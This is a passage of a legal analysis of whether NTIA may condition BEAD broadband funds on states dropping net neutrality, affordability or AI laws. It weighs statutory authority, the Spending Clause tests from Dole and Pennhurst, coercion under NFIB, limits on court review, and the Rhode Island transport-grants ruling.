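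NTIA then put the exemption into section 50, often called Condition 50, of the general terms that every state signs. According to NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026), a state promises not to enforce against a subgrantee any law that "directly or indirectly" regulates the rates, terms or conditions of broadband service, or that imposes net neutrality or similar rules. NTIA says this gives providers an enforceable contractual right.

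The condition applies well beyond the networks that BEAD pays for. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth: No State Net Neutrality, Affordability Laws for BEAD Participants*, Roth said it would protect a provider throughout its service area in a state during the four-year construction period. But Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, reports that the final term lasts 14 years and covers laws that a state has yet to pass. In California, the providers due to receive most of the money include Comcast, AT&T and Verizon, so the exemption could affect a large part of the state's broadband market.

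New York has so far refused to treat its broadband price cap as suspended. The law limits what large providers may charge low-income households, to $20 a month for some plans. Asked about the condition, a spokesperson for the state's broadband office told Broadband Breakfast, in *NTIA to BEAD Winners*, that all providers "must follow all applicable laws", including the price cap. New York had not signed its grant agreements with providers at that point.

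California had until November 1, 2026, to decide whether to accept a $1.4 billion BEAD award that would bring service to 270,000 homes and businesses. Public Knowledge, a group that supports net neutrality, estimated that the award's terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that when the state accepted the award, it said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which require certain phone companies to offer basic service to anyone in their territory. The disagreement may become an open conflict when California next tries to enforce one of these rules against a BEAD provider.

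Condition 50 shows that NTIA is willing to use BEAD to put pressure on state laws, and that this can work, as it did with the $15 plans. However, California could sign its agreement and dispute the terms afterward because NTIA had offered it the money. Under the December order, a state with a listed AI law would be ineligible from the start, so it would probably have to challenge the exclusion before it received anything.

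## Whether withholding the money would be lawful

Congress may attach a wide range of conditions to BEAD money, within limits that the Supreme Court has drawn from the Constitution's Spending Clause, which lets Congress spend for the general welfare. An agency may impose only conditions that Congress has authorized. Cruz's provision would have been an act of Congress, so it had to meet only the constitutional limits. The December order must meet those limits and also have a basis in the existing BEAD statute, which does not mention AI.

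### The argument for NTIA's authority

The approval rules that the order cites use broad terms, "in the public interest" and "effectuates the purposes", which Congress left NTIA to apply. The government can argue that a network serves its purpose only if people want to use it, and that people increasingly want fast connections for AI applications. If state laws make those applications scarcer or worse, demand for the networks falls and the public gets less for its money. On this view, NTIA may consider a state's AI laws just as it considers whether a project costs too much.

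NTIA's position is probably strongest on the leftover money, because the agency has withdrawn its approval of non-deployment uses and can decide which further uses are "necessary" under the catch-all category. Jeff Lopez, the head of New Mexico's broadband office, told Broadband Breakfast that NTIA is running the second building round under a different authority, which gives it more freedom than it had in the first. Sean Conway, a former NTIA lawyer, also thinks the statute gives the agency considerable leeway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

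### Why the statute favors the states

The approval test applies to "the use of funds proposed", not to the state that proposes it. A program that lends laptops to older residents serves BEAD's purposes equally well in Colorado and in a state with no AI law. McGrail adds that courts read a general phrase like "public interest" in light of the words around it, which here concern connecting homes and institutions. Similarly, the catch-all widens the range of things a state may buy without letting NTIA decide which states may buy them.

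The allocation formula is another problem for the government. McGrail argues that NTIA would override the formula by excluding a state because of its laws. NTIA might reply that the statute already allows for exclusion, since a state's money goes to other states if it fails to win approval. But the state can first resubmit its plan, and then its local governments can apply in its place. Neither step would be available if the state were ineligible from the start.

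States could also point out that NTIA has approved all 56 final proposals. Under the U.S. Code, once NTIA approves a state's final proposal, it "shall make available" the rest of that state's allocation. NTIA would probably answer that it approved only the construction plans and left decisions about other uses of the money for later. That is plausible, but the statute provides for a single final proposal covering the whole remainder, so NTIA would have to explain why it could split the decision in two.

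The argument about demand for networks also has no obvious limit. McGrail observes that NTIA could use it to withhold money from states with strict cryptocurrency rules, because blockchain applications need fast connections too.

The factual link between AI laws and broadband is weak as well. Bullock finds it hard to imagine how transparency rules for AI companies would significantly affect broadband construction. Withholding the money could reduce demand for broadband, because states may spend it on helping people get online. It might also hurt the AI industry directly. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, has proposed spending his state's leftover money on AI infrastructure and training, and the analyst Blair Levin warned that a backlash from states could "slow, rather than accelerate" construction of facilities the industry wants, Fierce Network reports.

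If a court still found the statute ambiguous, it would probably turn to rules that require Congress to speak clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to claim power over matters of "vast economic and political significance". Billions of dollars and the direction of national AI policy probably qualify. But courts have mostly applied the doctrine to regulations, and the government could argue that a grant condition is less drastic because a state can refuse the money. McGrail replies that the underlying concern, that agencies will find sweeping powers in vague language, is the same for both.

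*Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) fits the dispute better because it is about grants. The Supreme Court held that Congress must state grant conditions "unambiguously" so that states can decide "knowingly" whether to accept them. A state official who read the BEAD statute in 2021 would have found requirements for network speeds, cybersecurity and low-cost plans, but nothing to suggest that the state might have to give up a law on algorithmic discrimination.

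Stephanie Weiner, NTIA's former chief counsel, made a similar distinction in a dispute over state broadband affordability laws. She told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, for its *Experts*, that NTIA has "considerable discretion" over grant terms but "must have legal authority to impose those conditions".

### The five constitutional tests

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Courts usually treat the opinion's limits on grant conditions as five tests. The Court wrote them for Congress, but Judge John McConnell's *Memorandum and Order* (2025), a Rhode Island ruling on transport grants, applied them to an agency too.

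A condition must serve the general welfare. Courts give Congress wide latitude on this, and promoting AI innovation would probably be enough for both the Senate provision and the order.

Under the *Pennhurst* rule, states must also have clear notice of the condition. The Senate provision was stronger on this point because it would have put the condition in the statute itself. But the June 25 text left states unsure whether their original awards were at risk, and a state can't choose knowingly if it doesn't know what it could lose. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise removed much of that uncertainty. Under the order, NTIA would presumably describe the condition before states took the leftover money. McGrail argues that this is not enough, because states must be able to find a condition in the statute or in rules that the statute clearly authorizes. The notice test therefore depends on whether the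 statute clearly authorizes the condition, which is also the question in the dispute over NTIA's authority.

The condition must relate to the purpose of the grant. In *Dole*, the drinking age and the highway money both concerned safe travel. Cruz's new $500 million could have paid for AI infrastructure, so a condition about AI laws was fairly directly related to that money, though less so to the older broadband money. The order has to rely on the argument about demand. Conway told Broadband Breakfast that the "most interesting legal question" would be how NTIA explains the connection in its notice. He thought the order's instruction to describe the harm from "fragmented" state rules was an attempt to meet this test. McGrail considers whether the condition meets the test a close question, but doubts it will decide the case. A court that accepts the demand argument as a reading of the statute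 will probably accept it here too.

A grant also can't induce states to act unconstitutionally. Leaving AI companies unregulated does not ordinarily violate anyone's constitutional rights, so neither text appears to fail this test, though the details of NTIA's notice could change that for the order.

Finally, the offer must not be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion". The main precedent is *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid money to make them expand the program. More than 10 percent of a state's overall budget was at stake. McGrail compares this with West Virginia, one of the states with the most to lose under the order. Its estimated non-deployment money equals about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion annual budget:

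0.028 × $20.4 billion ≈ $571 million

West Virginia could lose $571 million in BEAD money, but the loss would have to exceed $2.04 billion, over three and a half times as much, to match the threat in *NFIB*. BEAD money is also a one-time grant, while Medicaid money arrives every year. Spread over four years, $571 million is about $143 million a year, or 0.7 percent of the state's budget.

The Senate provision could have put more money at risk, because the deobligation clause also covered a state's construction money. That money would still have been a small share of a large state's budget. California's $1.9 billion award, for example, was about 0.6 percent of its $327 billion budget. Rural states with small budgets would have had a better argument, especially under the June 25 text.

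McGrail concludes that coercion "likely isn't a problem for the administration". Bullock writes that the order is "arguably, impermissibly coercive", but he does not compare the sums with state budgets. Considering only the size of the sums, McGrail has the better argument.

However, besides the amount of money at stake, it mattered in *NFIB* that Congress was threatening funds from a program states had already joined. States likewise entered BEAD years before anyone proposed an AI condition, and the government has already obligated the money. In the Rhode Island case, the Transportation Department argued that its condition was not coercive partly because it did not apply retroactively to existing grants. NTIA would find that harder to argue, although it could say that states never had final approval to spend the leftover money.

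This history somewhat strengthens the coercion claim, but probably not enough to make up for the difference in size. It helps the states' notice argument more, because it is hard to say they knowingly accepted a new condition on an old award. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise also put older awards at risk, but a state could have avoided that risk by declining its share of the new $500 million.

### The limits on court review

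The states' larger problem may be getting a court to consider these arguments. Subsection (o) of the BEAD statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which states normally challenge federal agencies. This exemption probably rules out a claim that the AI notice is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning unreasonable or poorly explained.

Subsection (n) is a more serious obstacle. It sends every challenge to a BEAD decision to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and requires that court to uphold the decision unless it involved corruption, fraud, bias or similar misconduct. Read literally, the subsection means NTIA could misinterpret the statute in good faith and still win.

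States could argue, among other things, that a decision NTIA had no power to make is not a decision "under this section", so subsection (n) does not apply. Lawyers call such a decision *ultra vires*, or beyond the agency's powers. Courts sometimes hear these claims outside the normal channels, but the Supreme Court emphasized in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that such review is narrow. It rejected the claim in that case because Congress had provided another route to court.

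The states would respond that subsection (n) does not offer a real alternative, because a court limited to looking for fraud could never decide whether NTIA had exceeded its authority. McGrail adds that it would be odd for Congress to give a broadband agency sweeping power over AI policy and also shield its use of that power from the courts, as the government's reading implies.

Constitutional claims are more likely to be heard, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring them. The *Dole* tests could therefore matter more than they first appear to. The notice test involves much the same question as the statutory argument, so states could present their best statutory points as a Spending Clause claim.

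Some opponents also object that withholding the money would be an impoundment, a refusal by the executive branch to spend what Congress has appropriated. In a letter of March 10, 2026, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) called any withholding over AI laws "blatantly unlawful and a clear impoundment". This objection would be strongest if NTIA held on to the money. If NTIA gave an excluded state's share to other states, the money would still be spent, and the dispute would be about the formula.

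A ruling on a related program gives this objection some support. *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* (Tribble, 2026) reports that a federal judge held that Trump could not unilaterally end the $2.75 billion Digital Equity Act. Congress passed that act in the same infrastructure law as BEAD. But cancelling a program challenges Congress more directly than adding a condition to one, and the judge also agreed with the administration that the program could not use race as a factor in awarding grants.

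### The transport grants case

The closest precedent is McConnell's ruling of November 4, 2025. Twenty states had sued the Transportation Department over a new condition that required grant recipients to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. Like the AI restriction, the condition grew out of an executive order. The department's own order applied "to the maximum extent permitted by law", wording very close to that of section 5(a), but this did not save the condition. McConnell ruled against it on three grounds:

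- The department had exceeded its statutory authority. It relied on its broad mission, which includes the "general welfare" and economic growth, and on catch-all clauses in some grant statutes. McConnell held that such clauses could not support conditions unrelated to the rest of the list or to the program's goals.
- The condition was arbitrary and capricious, mainly because the department had considered factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
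- The condition violated the Spending Clause. It had no reasonable connection to transport projects, its wording was probably too vague for states to know what they were accepting, and the department had adopted it to coerce them.

According to a notice from the U.S. Department of Transportation, the court removed the condition from all of the department's grant agreements and permanently barred the department from enforcing it against the states. The government appealed, but on January 13, 2026, it asked the appeals court to dismiss the appeal, and the states agreed (Calenda and Zurier, *Defendants-Appellants’ Assented-to Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal*, 2026). This left McConnell's decision without an appellate ruling upholding it, so a judge in Washington could find it persuasive but would not have to follow it.

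McConnell's first ground would help the states most in a BEAD case, because NTIA would also rely on broad purposes and a catch-all provision. Subsection (o) probably prevents the states from using his second. The government has a better argument on the third than it did in Rhode Island, because AI is more closely related to broadband than immigration enforcement is to roads, and because the sums are much smaller than all federal transport funding.

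The government would also have stronger procedural defenses. The Transportation Department cited several laws that require certain challenges to be heard in particular courts, but McConnell found them irrelevant because the department's policy covered all transport grants and did not invoke those laws. NTIA's notice would concern one program, and the order expressly cites the BEAD statute. The department also argued that the case was a contract dispute, which would belong in a specialized claims court. McConnell rejected that argument, partly because the states had not yet signed agreements containing the condition. States that have already signed BEAD awards might find the argument harder to defeat if they sue over money due under those awards.

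Other courts have repeatedly found the administration's funding threats unlawful, according to *More than 24 states sue Trump administration after it put conditions* (Casey, 2026). The article covers a July 2026 suit by more than two dozen states over election and immigration conditions on disaster funding, one of scores of challenges to such threats. These rulings suggest that judges are skeptical of conditions Congress did not authorize, but they matter less for BEAD if its unusual review rules keep a court from deciding whether Congress authorized the condition.

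### Why states have not yet tested the order

No state appears to have sued over section 5(a). Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. But a court might dismiss a challenge as premature if it is filed before NTIA issues its notice. In the transport case, the states sued only after the department had begun adding the condition to its grant agreements.

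A funding condition can influence a legislature even if a court would eventually strike it down. In January 2026, Sehgal told Vermont lawmakers that it was unclear whether NTIA had the authority to withhold the money, then asked, "Does it matter?" (*AI Executive Order Presentation*, 2026). Bullock thinks the prospect of losing the funds for years during a lawsuit could be enough to discourage some states from passing AI laws. He expects the pressure to be greatest in Republican-led states, whose politicians have more reason to avoid a fight with the administration.
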